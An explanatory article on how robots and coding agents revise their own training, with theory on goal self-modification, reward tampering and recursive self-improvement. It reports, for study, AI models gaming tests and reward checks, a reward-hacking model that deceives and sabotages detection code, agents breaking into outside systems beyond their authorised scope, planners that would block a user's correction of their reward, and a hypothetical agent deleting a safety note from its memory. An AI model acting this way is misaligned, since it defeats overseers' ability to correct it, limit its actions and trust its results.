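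In the first stage, an agent builds what the robot needs to practise unattended: limits on where and how it can move, a routine that resets the scene, and a program that checks for success. For the success check, people provide a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. They also set targets for accuracy and speed. For pin insertion, the agent's program combines the pin's visual alignment, the height of the gripper and estimates of force. People assess the work and the agent revises it. In the next stage, agents can call the finished tools but cannot edit them.

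In the second stage, the agent may edit the training code. It reads research papers, proposes a change, trains a policy, runs it on the robot and examines the recordings. It can use imitation learning, reinforcement learning or both. For pin insertion, its instructions set a target of 50 consecutive successes. Each agent works in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that covers a single code repository. There it can run commands without asking a person and has unrestricted internet access.

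Up to eight robot stations work in parallel, each with its own agent. The agents share code through Git, a standard tool for tracking changes to software, and copy successful changes to the learning process from one another. Xiao and colleagues also had agents summarise what they had learned from pin insertion. Agents that started with this summary reached a high success rate on a new task, inserting a graphics card.

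In one pin-insertion run, the agents tried more than 80 ideas. One of the most useful was penalising the policy for deviating too far from the human demonstrations, which raised the team's score by 10.8 percentage points. Changing the number of examples in each training update added 0.9 points. These are ordinary engineering adjustments, but the agents chose, coded and tested them without human involvement.

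The progress curve on NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project page includes a larger step of 12.5 points, labelled "Re-evaluate". The curve tracks each agent's best score so far, averaged over the team. A best score can never fall, so if this step came from retesting existing policies, some of the apparent progress may be luck.

### What the 99% success rate measures

Xiao and colleagues' main result is a 99% success rate on tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into position, inserting pins and cutting a zip tie. They define success as completing the task in one continuous run with up to eight retries, a measure the project page calls "pass@8". The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* gives the figure without mentioning the retries.

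The retries make a large difference. If a run contained eight independent tries, each with probability p of success, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − p)⁸

Setting this to 0.99 gives p ≈ 0.44, so a robot that failed more than half of its individual tries could reach 99%. The real tries are not independent, because the robot can see what went wrong and correct it. Xiao and colleagues argue that such recovery matters for delicate work, which is fair when a failed try does no harm. The measure is less suitable when the first mistake breaks something.

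Going from one agent and robot to eight cut the search for a solution to Push-T, a block-pushing task, from about five hours to two. For pin insertion, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The faster Push-T search used more equipment time in total, about 16 station-hours across the eight stations compared with 5 for the single station. The agents' use of language-model computing grew faster than the number of robots, partly because they spent more time reading one another's work.

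All three agents solved Push-T in simulation, but two failed on the real robot. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to friction, contact and object movements that vary between trials and between machines. A simulator gives an agent fairly consistent feedback on each change it makes, but on hardware one lucky or unlucky trial can lead the agent to misjudge whether a change helped.

In the Push-T comparison, the agents improved the robot by rewriting its control program without training a neural network, so they were editing the learner, in Han and colleagues' terms. Pin insertion is the clearer case of process revision, because the agents edited the code that trained later policies.

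### Whether anything exploited the success check

The agents measure their progress only by the success check, so its errors can affect everything they build. Xiao and colleagues took several precautions. In the zip-tie task, the agent's program uses two camera views to judge whether the strap has passed through the head, since one view could be misleading. While developing the program, the agent could study the program's mistakes on a separate set of labelled recordings, but could not train on them or change how accuracy was calculated. In a simulated kitchen, the team also removed commands that would have revealed the objects' true positions or let a program restart a failed attempt.

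The paper reports no case in which an agent or policy exploited a success check. This is weak evidence that none did, because the paper also gives no false-positive rate for the finished checks during policy training. An agent cannot rewrite a fixed check, but a policy can still learn behaviour that the check wrongly accepts, as the *CriticHack* policies did with a frozen reward model.

Retries can also multiply a small error in the success check. Suppose the check wrongly accepts 2% of failed tries and a run ends at the first apparent success. If the errors are independent, a robot that never completed the task would still pass about 15% of runs with eight tries (1 − 0.98⁸). A systematic error would be worse, because agents that keep any change that raises the score could find the error and train the robot to exploit it.

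The vision tools behind such checks make mistakes. Many of the agents' programs rely on SAM3, a model that outlines a named object in an image. In tests on 20 objects in the simulated kitchen, SAM3 found 14 with the original descriptions at the higher image resolutions, and 17 when an agent could reword the descriptions. Those tests measured how well programs could find objects to pick up, so they do not give an error rate for the zip-tie or pin checks. But because such tools can miss objects, a team should compare a sample of the check's results with a person's judgement after the policy has improved, when the policy's failures may look different from those in the original recordings.

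### What the policy can and cannot edit

In all of these systems, separate software changes how the policy is trained, within limits that people set. The policy has no control over its own training.

| System | What goes in | What the software changes | What later rounds keep | What people fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIND | Workspace images and recent results | The next task and the small correction network | Task records and learned corrections | The task list, feasibility rules and weighting formula |
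| Eureka | Simulator code, task description and training report | The reward program | The best reward and its report | The fitness function, training algorithm and search procedure |
| DrEureka | The same, plus a safety instruction and tests of the simulated physics | The reward program and the range of simulated physics | The best reward, used to train the final policies | The fitness function, safety instruction and search procedure |
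| ENPIRE | Papers, logs, recordings and success results | Training code or control programs | Shared code and written lessons | The task and the approved reset, safety limits and success check |

The coding agent in ENPIRE does not get better at programming when the pin-insertion policy gets better at inserting pins. The policy learns from the work, but the weights of the agent's language model stay the same. Only the code, results and notes carry over for the agent to read in the next round.

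The risk of unintended change depends heavily on the agent's permissions. An agent that can edit training code but not the success check could remove demonstrations of slow, careful movement because they lower the success rate. The resulting policy might pass every test and still move in a way its designers would reject. Someone who inspected only the policy's inputs and outputs would find no way for it to have changed its own training, because the agent made the change.

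### Unitree's Rehearsal project

Unitree Robotics, a large Chinese robot manufacturer, wants to make this way of working routine. In October 2026, its founder, Wang Xingxing, announced a project called Unitree Rehearsal. According to Xataka's *La carrera entre China y EEUU por los humanoides entra en otra*, AI agents look for research papers, write control code, and test and train it in simulation. The best results then go to real robots for verification. A separate evaluation system, with human input where necessary, scores those results for the next round.

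Wang called it the company's most important initiative of the year, according to Báo Mới's *Robot hình người sắp biết tự viết mã, tự cải thiện*. People can still assess performance and give feedback, but the stated aim is to automate the cycle fully. A video at the event showed robots using GPT-6 to map routes and plan movements without training for each task, but not how reliably they could do this in unfamiliar places.

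The announcement is much stronger evidence of Unitree's plans than of what its system can do. Xataka describes the system as closer to a proof of concept, with its efficiency, skill transfer and real-world success still unproven. A few weeks later, in Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026), Wang said that automated self-improvement had progressed more slowly in robotics, including at Unitree, than in large AI models. He also said that the company could manage the cost and technology of deploying 10,000 robots for testing and evaluation.

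## Whether a robot could change its own goals

In Eureka and ENPIRE, a program separate from the robot's policy revises how that policy learns. A robot that changed its own goals would go further, because its own actions would replace the aim that guided them. Ordinary training also changes what a policy pursues, and so does an engineer who edits the reward, but in those cases the change happens to the robot. For a robot to change its goal deliberately, it would have to meet three conditions:

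- Access: its actions can reach the place that holds its goal.
- Self-knowledge: it represents that fact, so it can predict that a particular action would change its goal.
- Incentive: something in its training or planning favours the change.

### An ordinary policy against the three conditions

The "goal" of a robot arm that opens drawers can mean the reward code, which runs on the training computer and usually stays there when the robot is deployed. It can also mean whatever aim the policy has learned, which exists only as a pattern in the policy's weights. The arm's movements cannot directly change either one.

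A robot could still change its goals indirectly. If it keeps learning, it influences its later weights, because its attempts become training data. Its body may also be able to reach the computer that runs it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) give the examples of a humanoid that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock. They do not count ordinary learning as self-modification, though. In their framework, a policy chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far, so an agent whose responses change under a fixed learning rule is still following the same policy.

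Self-knowledge is even less likely. A typical policy does not predict the results of its movements, so it never compares the results of pursuing its current goal with those of pursuing another. A vision-language-action model starts from a network trained on text, some of which may explain how machine learning works. But demonstrations of opening drawers do not train the model to connect that information with the movements of an arm.

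The arm also has little incentive to edit its goals, because practice cannot reinforce an edit that the arm has no way to make. It could still corrupt the score by accident. Suppose that during an attempt the arm bumped the camera used for scoring, and from the new angle the closed drawer looked open. The attempt would earn full reward, and training would make the bump more likely. The arm could learn this habit without representing what the bump did.

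An ordinary policy therefore has almost no way to change its goal deliberately. The theory of self-modification is mostly about a different kind of system, one that predicts the results of its actions and chooses the action with the best predicted result.

### Why a planner might protect its goal

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend, among other things, to keep their goals unchanged unless their designers counteracted this tendency. He explained why in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A planning system chooses actions by how well they serve its goal. One possible action is to change its own software, which affects everything it does afterwards. If the change gives the system a different goal, its later actions will serve that goal instead, so the change is usually a bad choice when judged by the present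 goal. Omohundro's example is a system with the goal of caring for books that acquires, through a fault or a malicious suggestion, the goal of burning them.

He names three exceptions, which arise because the system has to store its goal physically:

- The goal may refer to its own stored form. If the goal is to maximise the time for which the stored goal reads zero, the system serves it best by rewriting it.
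- The goal may take up so much memory that the system gains by deleting parts it expects never to use.
- In a conflict, the system may gain by adding a commitment to retaliate and showing the addition to its opponent as a deterrent.

The argument assumes that the system has an explicit goal. Omohundro expects capable systems to acquire one because inconsistent preferences lead to wasted effort. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in circles without ending up better off. Omohundro argues that a system that could revise itself would remove such inconsistencies and end up with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is.

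This argument is about where self-improvement would lead a very capable system. It doesn't show that training gives a robot a utility function, or how capable a system must be before the argument applies.

### Three ways to judge a future with a different goal

Even for a planner with an explicit goal, the conclusion depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent that differ in this respect. Each calculates a value Q for every available action and takes the action with the highest value:

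Hedonistic: Q = E[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₖ₊₁(hₖ) ], if the current policy chooses all later actions

Ignorant: Q = E[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₜ(hₖ) ], if the current policy chooses all later actions

Realistic: Q = E[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₜ(hₖ) ], if the policy in force at each later step chooses the action

Here t is the present step, and the sum runs over every step k from now on. The history hₖ is what has happened up to step k, and the utility function u scores it between 0 and 1. The discount γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less, and E is the average over what the agent expects to happen.

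A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the goal it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores every step by its present goal but assumes that changing itself will not affect how it acts. A realistic agent also uses its present goal but predicts how its modified self would behave.

Suppose the drawer arm is such a planner. It has ten attempts left and opens the drawer in 80% of them. It can also send a command that replaces its goal with "every attempt scores 1", after which it would stop moving. The table ignores discounting.

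| Agent | Predicted score if it keeps its goal | Predicted score if it replaces its goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic arm gives the command 10 points because its new goal will score all ten attempts as perfect. The realistic arm gives the command zero because its current goal counts open drawers, and an arm that doesn't move opens none. The ignorant arm predicts that it will keep opening drawers either way.

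Everitt and colleagues prove each of these results in general form. A goal that scores everything as 1 gives a hedonistic agent a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No policy can score higher, so switching to that goal is always optimal. An ignorant agent has no reason to make or avoid a change, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent makes only changes that leave its behaviour equally good by its original goal.

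The proofs assume an agent that chooses perfectly, can modify itself in any way at any time, and knows what each modification would do. No robot comes close to this. A robot that plans with a learned model of its surroundings would probably resemble the ignorant agent, because its model covers the table and the drawer but not the computer under the table that runs its software. Such a robot has no motive to rewrite its goal, but it also couldn't predict that an action was about to corrupt its software.

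Designers don't always want an agent to keep its original goal. If they specified the goal wrongly, a realistic agent would resist their attempt to correct it. If the goal is meant to improve through learning, the agent may modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, because trying uncertain actions usually lowers the expected score in the short run.

### When it pays to corrupt the evidence

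A planning agent can keep its goal and still defeat its designers' purpose by falsifying the evidence it uses to judge success. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace any of its observations.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can set the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box being there, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P, because the agent then receives 1 if the box exists. Leaving the box alone is worth at most

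P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1 = 1 − P(1 − r̄)

This generously assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent will use the box, at the latest, once P exceeds that amount, which rearranges to

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 would use the box by the time it was about 67% sure of it. At an average of 0.9, the threshold is about 91%. The more reward an agent expects without cheating, the surer it must be before cheating is guaranteed to look worthwhile.

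Ring and Orseau consider three other agents. An agent whose goal is defined by what it observes would use the box to fake success if that was quicker than achieving it. An agent that earns utility by predicting its inputs would make the inputs easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment would avoid relying on the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from fake inputs. These are ideal agents with unlimited computing power, and Ring and Orseau present their conclusions as arguments, not formal theorems.

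Much depends on how designers word the goal. Omohundro describes a chess robot that counts its wins in a memory register. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can raise the number without playing. Raising the count alone doesn't help if the goal is to win actual games, but that kind of goal is difficult because a robot learns about the world only through its sensors.

### Rocks, diamonds and corrections

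In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) state that for an agent to have an incentive to tamper, it must be able to change its reward process in a way that raises the reward it observes. They distinguish tampering with the reward function, the program that calculates the score, from tampering with the information that program receives. A self-driving car that exploited a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived would be tampering with the information.

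Their main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward mistakenly pays for rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the reward. On other squares, the agent can change the payments itself. The best possible behaviour depends on what the agent optimises:

| What the agent optimises | What it does |
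|---|---|
| Whatever reward it will observe | Sets the payment for both objects to 1 and collects both |
| Its present reward, allowing for later changes to its aims | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Its present reward, as if that reward would guide all its later actions | Neither avoids the user nor tampers, and collects diamonds once corrected |
| The user's intended reward, which it has to learn | Visits the user early, then collects diamonds |
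| The reward that would have resulted from following a fixed, safe policy | Works out that this reward would pay for diamonds and collects them |

An agent that plans with its present reward can block the correction if it foresees it, because the correction threatens its plan for collecting rocks. If the agent instead ignores future changes to its reward, it has no reason to prevent them. It may start moving rocks and later have to clear them away, but the user keeps control.

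Based on earlier analyses, Everitt and colleagues suggest that some ordinary algorithms may already differ in whether they account for future corrections. Q-learning values each action as if the best available actions will follow, so some versions may ignore future corrections. SARSA values an action by what the agent actually does next, so some versions may take them into account.

The safe results hold only under certain assumptions, such as that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the reward function, the agent might gain by changing it to appear more cooperative. The analysis can also rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because a particular agent may not benefit from a possible route to a higher reward.

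If a robot's policy and reward use the same camera, covering the lens with a picture of an open drawer would also block the policy's view, which makes a planner somewhat less likely to choose that action. A separate scoring camera removes this drawback. The OpenAI robot that only appeared to be grasping its object came close to this kind of tampering by making the camera's view misleading.

One proposed solution is to base the reward on the agent's model of the world, so that taping a picture over a lens earns nothing if the model still represents the drawer as closed. This works only if the reward function can read the model correctly and the model is accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges the need for accuracy with the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. It argues that an agent with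 such a poor model would fail in much simpler ways than by tampering with its reward.

### Simulated creatures that revise their rewards

Designers can also build a system whose reward is meant to change. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, created a simulated ecosystem of creatures that eat, breed and die. Every creature uses the same policy, which reinforcement learning can keep updating as they live. The reward at each moment is

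R = θ₁ · food eaten + θ₂ · offspring + θ₃ · pain + Σ θⱼ · change in holdings of item j

The last term covers four things that creatures can collect or exchange, including coins. Each θ is a weight that sets how much that part of life counts. Bailey's algorithm, RULE, changes the weights from one generation to the next:

1. A creature inherits its mother's weights, along with an expectation of how much reward each part of life should have brought by a given age.
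2. During its life, it adds up the reward it actually receives from each part.
3. When it becomes a mother, the software compares each total with the expectation for its age.
4. If the total is higher, the offspring inherits a slightly larger weight and a higher expectation. If it is lower, both go down.

Only the weight for pain stays fixed. Among the other weights, a mother passes on a larger one for whatever she happened to get more of, so a creature that gathers an unusual number of coins has offspring with a larger weight for coins. This rule alone could also strengthen the weight for a harmful activity, but creatures that waste time on such an activity have fewer offspring to inherit that weight.

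Bailey tested this with coins that were useless to the creatures but initially earned a reward of 0.3 each. The supply started at 10 coins every 10 seconds. After 10,000 seconds it had reached 107 in the slower test and 150 in the faster one, and it kept rising. Creatures that went on chasing coins starved or failed to breed. The table shows how many populations survived.

| What could change | Slower rise in coins | Faster rise in coins |
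|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The policy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The policy and the reward | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| The policy, the reward and inherited bodily traits | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Continued learning with a fixed reward delayed the collapse but never prevented it, because the policy was still learning from a reward that favoured coins. With RULE, the average weight for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04 in surviving populations. The creatures still picked up nearby coins, but they no longer gave up food or breeding opportunities for them.

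The updates could also increase the weight given to something useful. When picking up a coin supplied energy and made breeding more likely, the weight for coins rose to the maximum of 1, and the weight for ordinary food fell sharply. When coins were mildly poisonous and increased slowly, 9 of 12 populations survived. But when the coins were more poisonous and increased faster, all 12 populations died out before their rewards could adapt.

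Bailey also considered whether the policy might learn to steer the updates towards higher rewards. Under stable conditions, the weights did not rise systematically. But in the slower test with inherited bodily traits, the creatures evolved into large populations of small, short-lived animals, which eventually collected nearly all the coins and still survived. Bailey describes this as closer to cooperation between the learning processes than to reward hacking, though a designer who wanted the creatures to give up coins might disagree.

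Bailey chose the parts of the reward, their starting weights and the updating rule, and the creatures could not add a new part, so they did not decide to change their goals. In Han and colleagues' terms, a fixed revision operation R changed the improver φ. The experiment shows that a system can usefully revise what it rewards if its designers build it to do so, but it gives no evidence that an ordinary learning robot would start doing this by itself.

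Robots also do not breed, but Bailey suggests that agents that do not breed could periodically replace themselves with updated versions when their resources meet some condition. For a fleet of robots, someone would have to choose that condition, such as completing enough orders, and the robots' rewards would then adapt to it.

### A robot that asks what its reward should have been

In a thought experiment from AI safety research, a robot improves its reward by working out what its designers meant. The robot earns reward for destroying blue objects with a laser. The objects are cancer cells that a surgical team has dyed blue, but the reward is defined without reference to cancer.

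The robot learns to recognise cancer cells by their shape and how they change. It then finds that some cancer cells are not blue, that some healthy cells are blue, and that its reward falls if it fires too much. It infers that its reward is a rough substitute for destroying cancer cells. Until it knows more, it acts cautiously under all the plausible goals and asks its programmers which one they meant.

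The later stages are more troubling. As the robot improves, it can predict its programmers' answers and detect biases in them. It starts to rely on its estimate of what they would say if they were unbiased, so their actual answers no longer determine what it does. The programmers could earlier correct a wrong guess by answering, but the robot may now treat the correction as another biased answer.

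The early stages have practical problems too. There is no obvious rule for when the robot should ask, and the patterns it has learned may be hard to turn into questions a person can answer. A safeguard that rejects any goal offering suspiciously high rewards might also reject the right one. Ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce this sequence, so designers would have to build or train the system to carry out each step.

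### What happened to language models that learned to cheat

Large language models come closer to self-knowledge than the robots discussed so far, because the text they learn from describes how people train such models. In Anthropic's November 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments where cheating would earn reward.

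The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour also worsened in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It was deceptive about its aims and cooperated with harmful requests. When researchers asked for help with code meant to detect reward hacking, it sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent on longer tasks.

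The researchers then changed the instructions used during reinforcement learning to describe the cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour arose because the model had learned to associate its actions with breaking rules, and that a high reward for cheating was not enough to cause it.

Training caused these changes, so the study doesn't show a model choosing a new goal. It shows that reward hacking can have broader effects in a language model than the wrong-drawer errors in *CriticHack*. The setup made cheating unusually easy to learn because the researchers supplied information about it and chose vulnerable tasks. The results show what can happen once a model cheats regularly, but not how often ordinary training leads to this.

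Tests that seem to show a model protecting its existing goal also need careful interpretation. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reports that in one widely discussed test of self-preservation, researchers had instructed the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs. The result may show only that the chatbot followed an extreme instruction, not that it had formed a goal of surviving.

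The incidents of 2026 are harder to dismiss as products of a prompt, because the agents affected real systems. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had exceeded their authorised scope during security evaluations and broken into outside organisations' computers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face and concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. That is close to the concern behind reward tampering, although looking for the scoring method is not the same as changing it. The agents exceeded their permissions while working on tasks people had given them, and the incidents do not show that they replaced their goals.

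### Whether this applies to robots that language models direct

The evidence applies most directly to agents that write robots' training code. The agents in ENPIRE ran on the same kind of model that Anthropic studied, and they did similar work. If a model has learned to exploit programming tests, it does not lose that habit when it is given a robot to improve, and it might write training code that exploits a weak success check.

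It is less clear what would happen when a language model directs a robot by choosing among its skills. A tendency the model learned in programming tasks may not appear when it works with camera images and grasping commands. Good behaviour may not carry over either, since Anthropic found that the model's good behaviour in conversations did not extend to its work as an agent. A team would have to test the model while it was directing the robot.

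The case is even weaker for a vision-language-action model that outputs only movements. It may have started as a language model, but further training has changed its weights to produce actions, and it may no longer use much of what it learned from text. The network also may not link a wrong drawer to any idea of cheating. None of the robot experiments described so far tested whether a policy that learned one kind of reward hacking became worse in unrelated ways.

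An agent that edits reward code can change the next policy's goal even if it cannot change its own weights. But some of the agent's own goals may be stored in files, because many agents read written instructions and saved notes at the start of each session. Suppose an agent can edit its notes, and one of them reads "keep the arm slow when people are nearby". If slow movements lower the success rate, the agent might delete the note because it hinders the task, and its next session would begin without that goal. This would meet all three conditions for a deliberate change of goal, and the agent would need only permission to edit a text file.

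## How far adaptation is from open-ended self-improvement

Most robots that learn practise tasks that people listed in advance, which limits how much they can improve. A robot that already succeeds every time it restocks a freezer cannot raise its success rate, and FIND cannot practise any task beyond its eight. Open-ended self-improvement would have no such limit. It would also require robots to improve how they learn along with their skills, and there is much less evidence of robots learning better than of robots getting better at tasks.

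### Output that stays novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if what it produces stays both novel and learnable to an observer who studies it. Suppose the observer studies the first t products and then predicts product number T. Novelty means that, for any fixed t, products further in the future eventually become harder to predict. Learnability means that, for any fixed T, the observer's average prediction error falls as t grows.

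A robot arm that opens the same drawer every day soon stops being novel. A screen of random static never repeats, but studying it does not help anyone predict the next image. An arm that progressed from opening drawers to working latches, and then to repairing a broken drawer runner, could be both novel and learnable for as long as it kept finding new kinds of work.

This definition covers only what a system produces. A system could meet it with useless products, or without getting any better at producing them.

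### POET and evolved robots

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), by Wang, Lehman and colleagues, introduced a well-known attempt at open-endedness. POET generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains a policy for each one. It keeps these pairs in an archive, alters old courses to make new ones, and tries policies from one course on others. A policy that learned to cross one kind of ground can therefore become the starting point for learning to cross another.

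Evolutionary robotics applies a similar idea to populations of robots. Software generates many designs, tests them, usually in simulation, and copies the best ones with changes to the controller, the body or both. Bailey's simulated creatures also evolved, but selection depended on whether they survived and bred, not on a designer's score.

An archive or population can keep growing while the search procedure stays the same. Suppose a program makes each new course by raising one obstacle by a centimetre, and keeps the course if the walker's current policy crosses it in 20% to 80% of attempts. As the policies improve, higher obstacles qualify. After 1,000 rounds the courses are much harder and the learner x, the walker, is much better, but the improver φ still adds one centimetre and applies the same limits. Han and colleagues therefore look for evidence that later rounds inherited more than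 courses and policies, such as a revised rule for generating courses.

A procedure can also improve itself without getting better at making improvements. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that translates code into efficient machine instructions, applied to its own code. The first pass might make the compiler 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gains would shrink to zero. The compiler would run faster, but it would still use the same methods to speed up code.

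### A test for a better way of learning

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with defining recursive self-improvement as a growing capacity to improve, as opposed to better performance at tasks. Han and colleagues propose a way to measure that capacity. The gain G from a learning procedure φ is

G(φ) = J(Uφ(x₀)) − J(x₀)

Here x₀ is the starting learner, and Uφ(x₀) is the learner that φ produces from it within a fixed budget. J is the score on independent tests that played no part in training. If φ′ is the revised procedure, its advantage over the original is

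ΔG = E[G(φ′) − G(φ)]

where E is the average over repeated runs, starting learners and groups of tasks. Suppose an arm opens 60% of unfamiliar drawers, and each procedure gets 20 hours with an identical copy of it. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | Success after original procedure | Success after revised procedure | G, original | G, revised | ΔG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The revision helps | 66% | 72% | +6 | +12 | +6 |
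| Both procedures do harm | 50% | 56% | −10 | −4 | +6 |
| The revision is worse | 68% | 65% | +8 | +5 | −3 |

When both procedures do harm, ΔG is still +6, because the revised procedure does less damage. Both copies start at 60%, so ΔG is the difference between their final scores and doesn't measure whether either copy improved. Han and colleagues therefore also require the revised procedure's own gain to be positive. When the revised procedure is worse than the original, a team that ran only the revised one would still see success rise from 60% to 65% and might conclude that the revision had worked.

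The test has two versions. In the first, both procedures learn from the same recordings, which shows how well each uses experience. In the second, each procedure collects its own experience within the same limits on robot time, computing, human help and other resources. If a revision changes which drawers the arm practises on, only the second version can show any benefit.

Physical robots make a fair comparison harder. Han and colleagues note that returning a robot to the same pose may not restore the condition of the objects or the temperature of its motors. They recommend testing an unchanged learner alongside the others to detect such drift, and trying both the original and revised procedures on several starting learners, since a revision may help only the robot it was developed with. The comparison should also count the resources used to find the revision, including those spent on failed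 candidates.

### What the robot experiments establish

The experiments that Han and colleagues collect differ clearly in what they show, though the paper does not count how many published systems reach each of its levels. Some systems correct only the current attempt (L0). For example, RoboMonkey generates several possible actions and checks them before the robot moves, and CycleVLA predicts failures and backs up to an earlier stage of the task.

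Most of the measured gains are lasting gains in skill, or L1. RoboCoach, which uses a learned model of the world to guide practice, raised a real robot arm's average success on three tasks from 13.3% to 75.0%, using 150 additional human demonstrations over three rounds. Spreading the extra practice evenly raised success to only 30.0%. The two gains are 61.7 and 16.7 points, so ΔG, as defined above, would be 45 points if both methods used the same resources.

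EmbodiRSI makes a similar comparison in simulation. The success rate was 79.9% when the system adapted its data collection to the robot's weaknesses and 59.3% when it did not. Both versions kept 400 recordings per subtask, although Han and colleagues caution that these may have taken different amounts of effort to collect. These comparisons between ways of gathering experience are useful, but they don't by themselves show that a system turned the weaker way into the stronger one.

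Eureka's changes to reward code and ENPIRE's changes to training code are examples of L2. PhysicalRSI 1.0 keeps its foundation model frozen and revises its harness, the software that supplies the model with information, runs its skills and checks the results. PhysicalRSI 1.0 tests candidate changes and carries the selected ones into later versions. Such a change counts as L2 if it affects later learning, but not if it affects only how the robot carries out tasks.

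On L3, Han and colleagues mostly explain how researchers should run the comparison. They do not treat the published task scores as proof of a better improver.

### Programs that improve the program doing the improving

The link between skill and self-improvement is more direct in software, because a program that gets better at editing code may also get better at editing itself. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a simple program that prompts a language model for improved versions of some code and keeps the highest-scoring one. They then ran this improver on its own code. On a small set of other programming tasks, the revised improver produced better solutions than the original. This is close to the ΔG test, because it compares two improvers by what they produce. The language model's weights stayed the same, so only the program around it had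 improved.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that could rewrite any part of its code once it had proved that the change would help. The newer system uses testing instead of proof. A coding agent edits its own code, and the software tests the new version on programming problems. An archive keeps earlier versions as starting points for further edits. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The full system also did better than a version in which the agent making the edits never changed.

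POET's archive stores obstacle courses and walkers, neither of which generates the next course, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive stores agents that make the next edits. A better agent in that archive can therefore change how the rest of the search proceeds.

### 123 rounds without one success

In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) tried to bring this kind of self-improvement to a simulated robot. The task was to move mustard and mayonnaise from the counter of a simulated kitchen to the top shelf of a fridge, which took about fifteen steps. Language-model agents wrote the robot's task programs, improved its skills and installed new perception models. Physical tests in simulation determined which changes were kept. People could repair the harness, which here included the tests, the memory and the descriptions of the robot's motors, but they could not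 write the robot's skills.

The system ran for 123 rounds over several weeks and never completed the target task, though it made some progress. The condiments started out of the robot's view, and no prompt mentioned this. After people corrected the evaluator so that it reported the problem, the agent requested a model for choosing viewpoints, fixed a bug in a planner and built a skill for looking around. By round 16, the robot was searching for objects it could not see.

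The robot's perception models could find shelves but could not reliably tell which one was at the top. The agent could change code more easily than it could change what those models recognised, so it wrote geometric rules to pick out the top shelf. The skill grew to about 3,000 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds and still failed from new viewpoints. An open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters later identified the right shelf in all four recorded views that Wang tried. The agents adopted models of that kind only after a person suggested it, and then connected them to code that the robot never called.

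Long tasks also hide improvements. If p₁ to p₁₅ are the chances of completing each step after the steps before it, the chance of completing the whole task is their product. Suppose the first four steps each succeed half the time and the last ten each succeed 90% of the time. Raising the fifth step from 50% to 90% increases overall success by

0.5⁴ × 0.4 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.009

or less than one percentage point. Only about 6 attempts in 100 even reach the fifth step, so the agent has little evidence for improving it and the tests have little chance of detecting that it improved. In Wang's experiment, nearly all the accepted changes affected perception, the first stage of every task.

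The agent also learned to satisfy faulty tests. For many rounds, the evaluator counted a position as reachable if it lay within a sphere around the arm's base. The approach skill learned to park the robot at the edge of this sphere, to within a millimetre in hundreds of cases, where the arm could not reach the object. The agent's memory also recorded some untried requests for new models as failed attempts, which discouraged the agent from asking again.

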